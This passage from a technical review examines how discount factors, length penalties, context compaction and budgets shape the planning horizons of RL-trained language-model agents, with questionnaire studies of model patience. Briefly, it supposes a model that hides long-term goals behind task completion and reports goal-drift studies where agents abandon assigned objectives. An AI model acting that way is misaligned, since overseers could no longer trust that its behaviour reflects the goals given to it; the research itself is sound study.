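Liu and colleagues tested the effect in a guessing game. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Smaller values of γ led the model to use fewer turns and approach the researchers' benchmark of log₂ 50, or about 5.6. Perfect binary search needs at most six guesses and averages about 4.9. Liu and colleagues note that developers who use GRPO have instead encouraged efficiency by adjusting the maximum number of turns.

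The game suits discounting because a faster search does not reduce the chance of finding the number. In other tasks, the agent may need extra turns to succeed.

#### Using a discount to assign credit

Feng and colleagues instead use discounting to compare actions taken from the same state. Their method, GiGPO, finds turns where different attempts, or the same attempt at different times, reached an identical state, such as the same page of search results. It computes a second advantage by comparing the discounted returns that followed each action, and adds this to the advantage from GRPO.

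Suppose a shopping agent clicks on the wrong item at turn 3, goes back at turn 4, clicks on the right item at turn 5 and completes the purchase at turn 6. Without discounting, both clicks have a return of 1, because both came before a success. At γ = 0.95, the wrong click has a return of 0.857 and the right one has 0.95, so training favours the right one. The discount helps to identify the mistake, but only by counting the turns until the purchase, so it would also lower the return of a useful check that caused a delay.

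A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO succeeded on 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% when trained with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its success rate was as high as 75.2%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. These results support comparing actions from the same state but do not isolate the effect of γ. GiGPO sets γ to 0.95 by default, and Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *ProCredit* that GiGPO's developers adopted this value without testing alternatives. Later methods have kept the discounted returns. One of them, presented in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), allows up to 50 turns on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop.

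### The length tax

Ma and colleagues tested different discount factors on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks across several simulated applications. One task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the others. Their method, ProCredit, runs the task's acceptance tests after every turn and rewards any increase in the share that pass. Like GiGPO, it adds an undiscounted advantage for the whole attempt to a separate advantage for each turn. The experiment changed γ only in the turn-level advantage.

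They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, repeating each setup three times. The table gives average success rates on 168 test tasks.

| Method | Model size | Success at γ = 1 | Success at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit | 4 billion | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| ProCredit | 9 billion | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| ProCredit | 35 billion | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| GiGPO | 4 billion | 64.7% | 64.5% |
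| GiGPO | 9 billion | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 35 billion | 74.4% | 57.0% |

Discounting harmed the largest model most and made little difference to the smallest. ProCredit's results also varied more between runs with discounting than without. For its largest model, the standard deviation was 7.4 percentage points at γ = 0.95 and 0.9 at γ = 1.

Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call a length tax. If an agent adds one turn that leaves the environment unchanged, such as looking up information, every later reward arrives one turn later, so its contribution to the return from each earlier turn is multiplied by γ. At γ = 0.95, the extra turn reduces the discounted value of all later rewards by 5%, whether or not the information was useful, while at γ = 1 there is no reduction.

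The tax has the clearest effect in groups where every attempt succeeds. Their undiscounted advantages are all zero, so only the turn-level part affects learning. In training with γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this happened in only 5% to 16%.

The agents did learn to take fewer turns. The next table shows the results for the two smaller ProCredit models, with tasks grouped by how often agents trained with GRPO completed them.

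| Model size | γ | Easy tasks: turns, success | Medium tasks: turns, success | Hard tasks: turns, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1 | 18.4, 93.3% | 23.9, 73.8% | 33.7, 20.2% |
| 4 billion | 0.95 | 15.5, 92.6% | 20.2, 69.0% | 29.3, 17.9% |
| 9 billion | 1 | 16.4, 95.2% | 21.5, 78.7% | 31.2, 19.4% |
| 9 billion | 0.95 | 14.0, 88.6% | 18.0, 64.8% | 24.1, 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removes turns that medium and hard tasks need, but hardly reduces success on easy ones. This fits the smaller model well, but the 9-billion-parameter model's success on easy tasks also fell by 6.6 percentage points. Its success on hard tasks fell by half. Without discounting, it took about 31 turns on these tasks, well beyond the effective horizon of 20 turns at γ = 0.95.

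A discounted objective may favour a lower success rate if the agent finishes sooner. To check whether this explains the losses, one can multiply each success rate for the 9-billion-parameter model by 0.95 to the power of the mean number of turns. By this measure, the agent trained with the discount scores higher than the other agent on easy tasks (0.43 against 0.41), almost the same on medium tasks (about 0.26) and lower on hard tasks (0.028 against 0.039). This comparison is rough, because successful attempts may be shorter or longer than average. But it suggests that the discount made the agent worse at hard tasks even by a discounted standard, so a preference for finishing sooner may not explain the loss on its own.

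Another version discounted only in groups where every attempt succeeded. Its success rate was 71.7% for the smallest model, about the same as without discounting. For the two larger models it was 73.6% and 74.3%, between the results for full discounting and none. Favouring the shortest successful attempt therefore accounts for part of the drop in the larger models' success rates.

#### A small benefit over three turns

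*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a slight benefit from discounting. The agent solves mathematics problems by alternating between reasoning and running code, with at most three turns. Its average score on two benchmarks was 46.9% with γ = 0.9 and 46.2% with γ = 1. Scores were lower with stronger discounting, at 45.1% with γ = 0.7 and 45.4% with γ = 0.5.

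With three turns, a factor of 0.9 lowers the first turn's credit to no less than 0.81, so the penalty for longer episodes is small. The comparison may also involve more than the discount, because the scores listed for γ = 1 are identical to those of a run without partial rewards for failed attempts, another part of the method. Without those partial rewards, discounting lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that discounting itself helps.

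#### Adding discounted and undiscounted credit

The discounted versions of GiGPO and ProCredit may also undermine time consistency. Ma and colleagues point out that the undiscounted and discounted parts of the credit pursue different objectives. If the two parts had equal influence, a success u turns ahead would have the weight

d(u) = (1 + 0.95^u)/2.

This is an average of two exponential curves, so the combined weights are not exponential. The weights also restart at every step, because the method measures the delay from each turn in the run.

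Suppose an agent can submit its work after ten turns with an 82% chance of success, or spend ten more turns checking it and be certain of success.

| Date of judgment | Value of submitting after ten turns | Value of checking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.66 | 0.68 | Check |
| After ten turns | 0.82 | 0.80 | Submit |

The undiscounted part alone would always favour checking, and the discounted part alone would always favour submitting. Their sum favours checking at first and later favours submitting, which is the same kind of reversal a hyperbolic agent makes.

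The trained agent need not be naive about this, because training judges each action by what the agent did on later turns rather than by what an earlier plan called for. A sophisticated agent reasons in a similar way. The relative influence of the two parts also varies from group to group, because both methods rescale rewards within each group. Ma and colleagues measured success and run length rather than plan reversals, so it is unclear whether agents trained this way show the problem.

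### Discounting by token

The effect of a discount factor depends on whether it applies per token or per turn. If a turn contains 500 tokens, a factor of 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9999 per token. A factor of 0.95 per token would reduce the weight of a reward 100 tokens away to 0.006.

The unit of discounting also determines whether the agent has reason to use fewer turns or fewer tokens. Under discounting by turn, the length of the reasoning within a turn doesn't affect the discount, so the agent has an incentive to think longer and issue fewer commands. Under discounting by token, longer reasoning reduces the discounted reward.

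Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used a token-level discount to shorten reasoning on mathematics problems. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and left a separate reward for correct formatting undiscounted. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point on one benchmark, partly because the model sometimes omitted required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

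They prove that, with a finite set of policies to choose from, a discount factor close enough to 1 never sacrifices success for speed. To see why, suppose a policy succeeds with probability p and its successes take an average of L steps. When γ is near 1, its discounted value is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)].

As γ approaches 1, differences in the probability of success, p, outweigh any differences in length, so length matters only between policies that are equally likely to succeed. At γ = 0.9999, 100 extra tokens lower the value by about 1%, so they are worthwhile if they raise p by more than about 1% of its current value.

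In experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, discounting reduced the average response of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 218 to 170 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH benchmark, the average fell from 491 to 385 tokens and accuracy from 64.8% to 64.6%. For each model, they chose the discount that gave the shortest responses while maintaining accuracy on the training problems, which partly explains why the loss was small. Stronger discounts reduced accuracy.

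These results are compatible with the losses on AppWorld, because Ayoub and colleagues adjusted the discount until it had little effect on success, while Ma and colleagues tested a fixed discount factor that reduces a reward 30 turns away to 21% of its value.

### Length penalties

Developers can also shorten responses while keeping γ at 1, by changing the reward. Yang and colleagues describe several ways:

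- ThinkPrune gives no reward to a response that exceeds a token limit, and tightens the limit in successive rounds of training.
- LCPO penalizes departures from a length given in the prompt.
- DAPO applies a penalty that grows as a response goes further past a threshold.
- LEASH strengthens its penalty when responses are too long and relaxes it when they are short.

A hard token limit amounts to a shorter fixed lifetime. The other penalties change which outcomes earn reward, but not how the agent weights rewards at different times. All of them depend on the total length of the response, so none restarts the count partway through. A fixed rule can therefore make an agent hurry without making it time-inconsistent. If the developer changes the rule between rounds of training, the agent may learn a new plan because its objective has changed.

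A penalty for every token also differs from a discount in how it treats failure. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of earning a reward of 1 if it writes another 2,000 tokens, and otherwise gets nothing. Under a token discount, continuing always has positive value, so giving up is never better. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, continuing adds a penalty of 0.2 for an expected reward of only 0.1, so stopping is better. The equivalence Ayoub and colleagues describe between small penalties and discounting therefore holds only for attempts that eventually succeed.

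Whether shortening responses makes them worse depends on how long they were to begin with. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with different forms of length control on mathematics and programming. In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a peak and then levelled off or fell. A length penalty may therefore remove useless text from one model's responses and necessary reasoning from another's.

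### The training objective and the trained agent

The training objective determines which behaviour receives credit, but we can't tell from it what the trained model values. Suppose one model cares only about completing its current task, while another cares about results a year later and has learned that completing tasks helps achieve them. If they behave identically during training, they receive the same rewards, and training with a discount factor of 1 and a 50-turn limit favours neither.

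The discount factor also applies to only one stage of training. Before that stage, language models learn to predict human text and then to imitate example responses. Neither of these earlier stages discounts future rewards, but both may affect a model's responses about waiting for money. A factor of 1 per turn therefore does not imply that the model will recommend waiting to someone choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. Researchers can test such choices directly with questionnaires.

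A model may not perform well at every length its objective covers. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training with GRPO. The trained models succeeded more often when many turns were available, but with few turns their advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original models did better.

To see why, the researchers gave both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model the same intermediate states and scored their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of states in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a small navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7% of states. Training had mainly improved the model's ability to recover from errors, which helps only if enough turns remain.

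This pattern fits an objective that gives a late success full credit, but it does not show that the model is patient. The model may have learned to correct mistakes because its training attempts contained many of them. The FrozenLake scores are also an imperfect test, because the researchers calculated them with a discount factor of 0.95, which penalized slower routes that the training objective treated as equally good. The programming scores do not have this problem, since they measure how many tests the code passes at each step.

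Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training and found that this improved performance across limits and lessened the decline in the quality of individual actions. Their experiments included very short limits. An agent trained with a limit of 50 turns may still be running at turn 500 after deployment. Its training objective gives zero weight to turns that late, but this does not predict what it will do there. Training has neither rewarded nor penalized such late actions, so the agent's behaviour depends on how it generalizes from shorter runs.

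## What replanning and limited context do to an agent's horizon

A language-model agent chooses each action based on the text in its context. Unless training has given it habits of persistence, it can keep to a plan or deadline only if that text includes it. The surrounding software controls what stays in the context and when a budget resets, so it affects how far ahead the agent plans and whether it keeps to its plans.

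### The run-time loop

Current agents work in a loop. At each turn, the model reads its context, which is all the text available to it, then reasons and issues a command. The result is added to the context for the next turn. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this context as the agent's working state because it holds the observations, constraints, partial progress and unfinished goals. Anthropic's engineering article *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the program that runs the loop a harness, and describes a separate log of everything that has happened, which can outlast the context.

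The agent chooses again at every turn, much like a receding-horizon planner, but it can reread its earlier plan. As with other agents, discounting can lead it to abandon its plans only if its implicit discount weights are not exponential and restart at each turn.

Most agents also work under a budget of turns, tokens or tool calls. In *R³-Bench* (2026), the agent sees how many actions it has used and how many remain. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a prompt gives the remaining token count after each step and instructs the agent to replan with it. But a limit works as a deadline only if the agent takes it into account. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that a standard agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. In *BAGEN* (2026),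 Lin, Wang and colleagues asked five leading agents to predict how much more budget they needed, and found that this skill correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with general ability.

When the context is nearly full, many harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarizes its history and continues from the summary. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent also keeps its most recent turns, and its success depends on the quality of the summary. Each new summary also covers the previous one, as *RECAP* (2026) explains, so a detail dropped once may be lost for good. Plans have a fair chance of surviving, since *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that most of the 29 compaction prompts it surveyed ask for decisions and next steps. But after compaction, the agent cannot tell a plan the model wrote from a fact the environment established, so it may hold to a poor plan too firmly.

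Work can also pass to another agent or a later session. *Do Not Restart* (2026) defines the successor's job as finishing the remaining work without undoing or repeating accepted progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues for passing on plans in files, because loss and distortion accumulate when plans are passed on only in summaries.

### What anchors the horizon and what restarts it

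The table below classifies each part based on an analysis of how it works. The last column lists what experiments have measured, which is usually not the horizon itself.

| Part of the loop | Effect on the horizon | What experiments have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget for the whole run | Anchors it, if the agent tracks what remains | Use and prediction of the budget |
| Written plan that stays in the context | Anchors the course of action, but not the weights behind it | How often agents follow the plan |
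| Summary that includes the plan and elapsed turns | Anchors it | Task success |
| Summary that omits them | Restarts it | Task success, repeated work |
| Budget that renews with each session | Restarts it, if the agent treats each session as the whole run | No direct test among the experiments here |
| Hand-off to another agent | Anchors or restarts it, depending on what the successor receives | Task success, retention of earlier decisions |

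Suppose an agent has 20 turns and plans to spend 15 on research and the last five on writing. After ten turns, a summary that omits the plan replaces its context, and the turn counter resets to 20. If the agent treats these 20 turns as the whole run, it again leaves the writing until the end. Repeated resets could postpone the writing forever, as LePlanner's moving deadline postponed its arrival. But if the agent did not expect the extra turns, its first change of plan is a reasonable response to new information.

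An agent may rush its work because it is wrong about its deadline. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early as it approached what it believed was its context limit. Compaction was not enough to fix this, so the engineers cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. Claude Opus 4.5 did not behave this way, and the resets were no longer useful. An agent that hurries for this reason may have consistent preferences and a wrong belief about when the run will end.

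### Choosing one step at a time

An agent can also fail at long tasks because it hardly considers later steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions that an agent answers by moving through a database of linked facts. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, it moves from the film to the director and then to a city. The agent always received a part of the database that contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain its failures.

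The researchers kept the model and the rest of the agent the same and compared four ways of choosing a move:

- Single-step choice takes the move with the best immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the best total scores so far.
- Lookahead follows each possible move for two steps before choosing.
- FLARE, their own method, simulates 16 continuations of up to three steps, has a language model score each whole continuation, and uses these scores to choose the next move. It then replans from the new position.

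Accuracy with single-step choice fell rapidly as questions required more steps. Beam search helped briefly, and lookahead slowed the decline. Wang and colleagues plot these declines as curves, and their dataset averages are consistent with them. Single-step choice answered 78.2% of questions correctly on WebQSP, where most paths have one or two steps, and 59.8% on CWQ, where they typically have two to four. The gap of about 18 points was almost the same with FLARE, so CWQ is probably harder for other reasons too.

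To see where the failures began, the researchers identified "myopic traps", which are first moves that score high immediately but make the answer unreachable or much further away, although a better move is available. The accuracy figures below are averages over four models and two agent frameworks.

| Method | Accuracy on CWQ | Accuracy on WebQSP | Accuracy on GrailQA | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after a first error |
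|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

When the researchers forced a correct first move, the methods performed about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. The first move therefore accounts for much of the difference in accuracy. The trap rates are weaker evidence of how often agents are short-sighted in ordinary tasks, because traps are defined as moves with a favourable immediate score.

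Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate scores can lose an arbitrarily large reward, assuming that the scores may ignore what comes later. If each score instead equalled the action's true long-term value, taking the highest-scoring action at every step would be optimal, by the Bellman equation. How well this works for a real model therefore depends on how much of the future its immediate judgments already include, and training can change that. On ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting succeeded in 77.4% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for FLARE and 61.3% for an untrained agent that reasoned one step at a time. The models Wang and colleagues prompted, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so their trap rates are a poor guide to current agents.

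None of this is plan reversal, because an agent that chooses by immediate scores has no long plan to abandon. FLARE does plan, but its three-step window moves forward at every turn, so it could in principle postpone a goal forever. Its remaining failures were more often loops and early stopping than bad first moves. Wang and colleagues attribute these to limited exploration and poor control over when to stop, but did not test whether the moving window contributed. On ALFWorld, a similar search that carried out its whole plan succeeded in 73.5% of tasks, 4.3 percentage points below FLARE, but with 200 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

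### How often agents keep their plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary reason-and-act loop. They counted a plan as kept if the agent completed every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took extra actions in between. Depending on the model and benchmark, agents kept between 12% and 68% of their plans.

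On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept longer plans less often. It kept 69% of plans with four or five steps, 64% with six or seven, and 45% with eight to ten. This decline could occur even if the agent's commitment did not weaken over time. With a constant 92% chance of keeping each step, it would keep about 69% of plans with four or five steps, 58% with six or seven, and 47% with nine.

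Forcing agents to follow the structure of their plans raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on a set of software repair tasks. The best method on ALFWorld ran several candidate plans and kept the most promising result, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain there.

### Other reasons for dropping a plan

An agent that forgets its plan can look as if it has changed its mind. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes an agent that played interactive games over 200 to 400 actions and kept its commitments in an external store. Removing the store raised the rate at which it abandoned its goals from 0 to 1. There were only two or three runs per condition, but the result suggests that the agent kept to its plan because of the stored text rather than a lasting preference in the model. In an example from *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), an agent had matched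 items to prices and planned how to distribute prizes. After a reset hid its records, it questioned the prices and looked them all up again.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts by agents to repair software. The standard plan in the agents' instructions was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it and check the fix. Reminding agents of the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models, though it clearly improved plan-following only for DeepSeek-V3. A reminder doesn't change the rewards or when they arrive, so the gain is easier to explain by memory or attention than by discounting.

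An agent can also have good reasons to change its plan, such as new information or better predictions. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs but followed the instructions more closely on hard ones. In other cases, models wrote faulty tests and then repeatedly failed to satisfy them. An agent that drops the step after such failures has learned that it is harder than it seemed. The developers supplied the plan in this study, so an agent that ignored it was not necessarily abandoning its own plan.

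An agent can also act differently in identical situations by chance, because language models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones. Across the four models, Liu and colleagues counted 96 cases in which a model solved a problem without the plan but failed with it. Only 31 of these differences persisted when they repeated the runs. A single run in which an agent departs from its plan is therefore weak evidence about its preferences.

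Hand-off studies have the same problem. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) includes 739 tasks that test how well a model continues unfinished work. In one task, the model should keep the selected project plan after the user changes the target region. *AstronOS* (Nie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of passing an agreed plan to a fresh session, where new test results required the agent to adjust the plan. Both designs are suitable for testing whether a successor updates a plan correctly, but the new facts make them unsuitable for detecting reversals.

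### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. In one setting, the agent's lasting goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back to its lasting goal almost perfectly even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Drift more often meant keeping the old, profitable stocks than buying new ones.

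To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length. This mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they instead filled the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

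*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. Messages pressed the agents to give up profit for lower emissions, and over 30 steps every model except GPT-4o-mini held to its goal almost perfectly. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and in a harder version with a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

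Re-anchored discounting makes a hyperbolic agent depart from its plan when a reward gets closer, while a drifting agent misses a planned change because it copies its earlier behavior. The experiments also tested conflicts between goals, rather than between sooner and later rewards.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) came closer to testing discounting. At each of 20 steps, an agent could eat one marshmallow and end the run, or wait. If it waited to the end, it received two. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, about 82% of agents waited to the end, 6% ate at the first step and the rest ate later.

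Discounting cannot explain those later failures, even though they look like broken plans. With s steps left, waiting is worth 2d(s) and eating is worth 1. As s shrinks, d(s) stays the same or rises, so waiting never becomes less attractive. An agent that prefers to wait at the start should wait to the end, whether it discounts exponentially or hyperbolically.

A small random chance of giving in, about 0.7% per step after the first, would produce the same number of late failures overall, but it would not explain the differences between models, some of which failed more often towards the end. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied its odds of eating at a given step by 8.65, compared with telling it to act as an adult. Agents that gave in late often mentioned fatigue, but Bogdanov and colleagues think the agents were probably reproducing the way people write about self-control.

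### A test that isolates plan reversal

The marshmallow task cannot show the usual hyperbolic reversal because the smaller reward is always available immediately. A better test would put both rewards on fixed future dates and change only the date of judgment. For example, an agent could choose between a smaller reward at turn 30 and a larger one at turn 40:

| Condition | Current turn | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
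|---|---|---|---|
| Advance choice | 0 | Turn 30 | Turn 40 |
| Later choice | 30 | Turn 30 | Turn 40 |
| Immediate choice at the start | 0 | Turn 0 | Turn 10 |

Comparing the advance choice with the later choice would reveal any plan reversal, and comparing the advance choice with the immediate choice would reveal any static reversal. Comparing the later choice with the immediate choice would test time invariance, the third property Halevy distinguishes.

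The experiment also has to rule out the other explanations. Every condition should start from a copy of the same saved state, with the same length of context and all the reward terms in view, so that forgetting can't affect the choice. Both rewards should be certain and fully described, so that the agent has nothing new to learn about them and no reason to predict them differently across conditions. The instructions should not say how to trade speed against reward, because the test would then measure obedience. Separating a change in preference from random sampling takes many runs. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in how often the agent chooses the larger reward would take roughly 400 runs per condition.

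Running the test both with and without the agent's earlier plan in view would show whether seeing the plan keeps the agent from changing its choice. Another version could test the effect of the budget by keeping the date fixed and setting the limit at 50 turns in some runs and 100 in others. Both rewards would have to fit within either limit, and unused turns would have to have no value. If the agent chose differently under the two limits, that would show that its horizon depends on its budget. It would count as a plan reversal only if the agent also changed its choice within a run while the budget fell as it had expected. None of the experiments above makes these comparisons. The search-budget experiment comes closest, but it counted searches rather than changes of plan.

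### Two meanings of "time horizon"

In measurements of AI capability, a model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human expert time, that it can finish with a given chance of success. Menon and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that the horizon for 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This horizon measures ability, not how much a model values distant outcomes, so an agent may finish a task that takes a person a day and give no weight to anything that happens afterwards.

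The capability horizon can grow without any change in discounting. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from mistakes has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If its chance per step rises to 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps.

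## How language models choose between sooner and later rewards

Researchers usually measure how a language model weighs sooner against later rewards by giving it questionnaires like those psychologists give people. Larger models' answers often fit a hyperbolic discount curve. But how patient a model appears varies greatly with the method, and answers collected on a single date cannot show whether it would later abandon a plan.

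### From choices to a curve

In the basic method, researchers offer a model a sum now or a larger sum later, and vary the larger sum until the model is equally likely to choose either. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,250 in five months, it gives a reward five months away a weight of 1,000/1,250, or 0.8. Researchers measure the weight at several delays and fit a discount function to the results.

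One measurement cannot determine the shape of the discount curve. A weight of 0.8 at five months fits both a hyperbola with k = 0.05 per month and an exponential with a monthly discount factor of about 0.956. At 60 months, the hyperbola gives a weight of 0.25 and the exponential gives 0.07, so a model offered $1,000 now would wait only for at least $4,000 under the hyperbola, or about $14,600 under the exponential. Most of the evidence about shape therefore comes from long delays.

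In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. The models in the paper range from small open ones to GPT-4o (2024). For each delay, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices to find the delayed amount that a model valued the same as $1,000 now. They then compared how closely a hyperbola and an exponential matched the discount weights calculated from those amounts.

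A hyperbolic curve fit GPT-4o's discount weights closely, and an exponential curve fit them poorly. Across models, the error of the hyperbolic fit fell as scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, rose (a correlation of about −0.58). The corresponding correlation for exponential fits was only about 0.09, which is little evidence for the paper's claim that they get worse with scale. The researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the result applies only to models that chose fairly coherently.

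Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic shape of the discount curve that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But that weight depends on the curve's steepness as well as its shape. For a reward 60 months away, a hyperbola with k = 1 per month gives a weight of 0.016, while an exponential with a monthly factor of 0.99 gives 0.55.

### Conflicting measurements of patience

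In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted hyperbolas to language models' choices involving sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Every model they tested discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, using the standard Kirby MCQ-27 questionnaire.

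The questionnaire has 27 items, such as a choice between $31 today and $85 in seven days. Each item has a value of k at which the two options are worth the same, about 0.25 per day in this example. Someone who takes the $31 has a higher k, and someone who waits has a lower one, so the answers together narrow k to a small range. This scoring assumes a hyperbolic curve, so the results are not evidence that the curve is hyperbolic.

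| Respondent | k per day | Delay that halves a reward's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Claude and Gemini models | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin-dependent patients | 0.025 | 40 days |

The models look patient only in comparison with people. A model with k = 0.0016 would value $1,048 in 30 days the same as $1,000 now, while a bank paying 5% a year would add about $4 to $1,000 over those 30 days.

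Rios-Sialer and colleagues then kept the immediate sums and delays from the questionnaire but varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where each model switched. This gave much higher values of k.

| Model | Way of answering | Items with a switching point | Median k at those points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Directly | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B | After step-by-step reasoning | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
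| Qwen3-8B | Directly | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B | After step-by-step reasoning | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |

All four medians are above the control group's 0.013, although the control group answered only the standard items. The medians leave out every item on which the model never switched. For example, after reasoning step by step, the 4-billion-parameter model preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. It had cited the risk of inflation when turning down a smaller sum.

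Reasoning made the 4B model keep choosing the immediate sum, while the 8B model compared the options more and switched its choice on more items. Reasoning most clearly increased the 8B model's choices to wait when the researchers told it to answer as a heroin-dependent patient. After reasoning, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 standard items, often writing that waiting would support its recovery. In one trial it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

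The written reasoning did not always match the answer. Playing the same patient, the 4B model wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. On another item, it chose $47 today over $924 later but switched to waiting when the later amount was $925, even though it gave nearly identical reasoning for taking the immediate money both times.

Some models may have no stable discount curve to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the premium for waiting. In most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, the chance of choosing the later payment did not change with the delay and premium in the way any ordinary discount function requires. Fitting a discount function to such answers still gives a value of k, but that value predicts little.

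### Choosing an option that arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. They offered 30 models a choice between an investment paying $20,000 in six months and one paying $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most of the 960 prompts stated a date by which the outcome mattered. When that date was one to five years away, only the six-month option could pay in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

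| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 82% | 97% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the main model in the study, nearly always chose whichever option came first in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same reward in only 0% to 6% of cases. This order effect, rather than guessing, explains its figures of 47% to 53%. The size of the reward made almost no difference.

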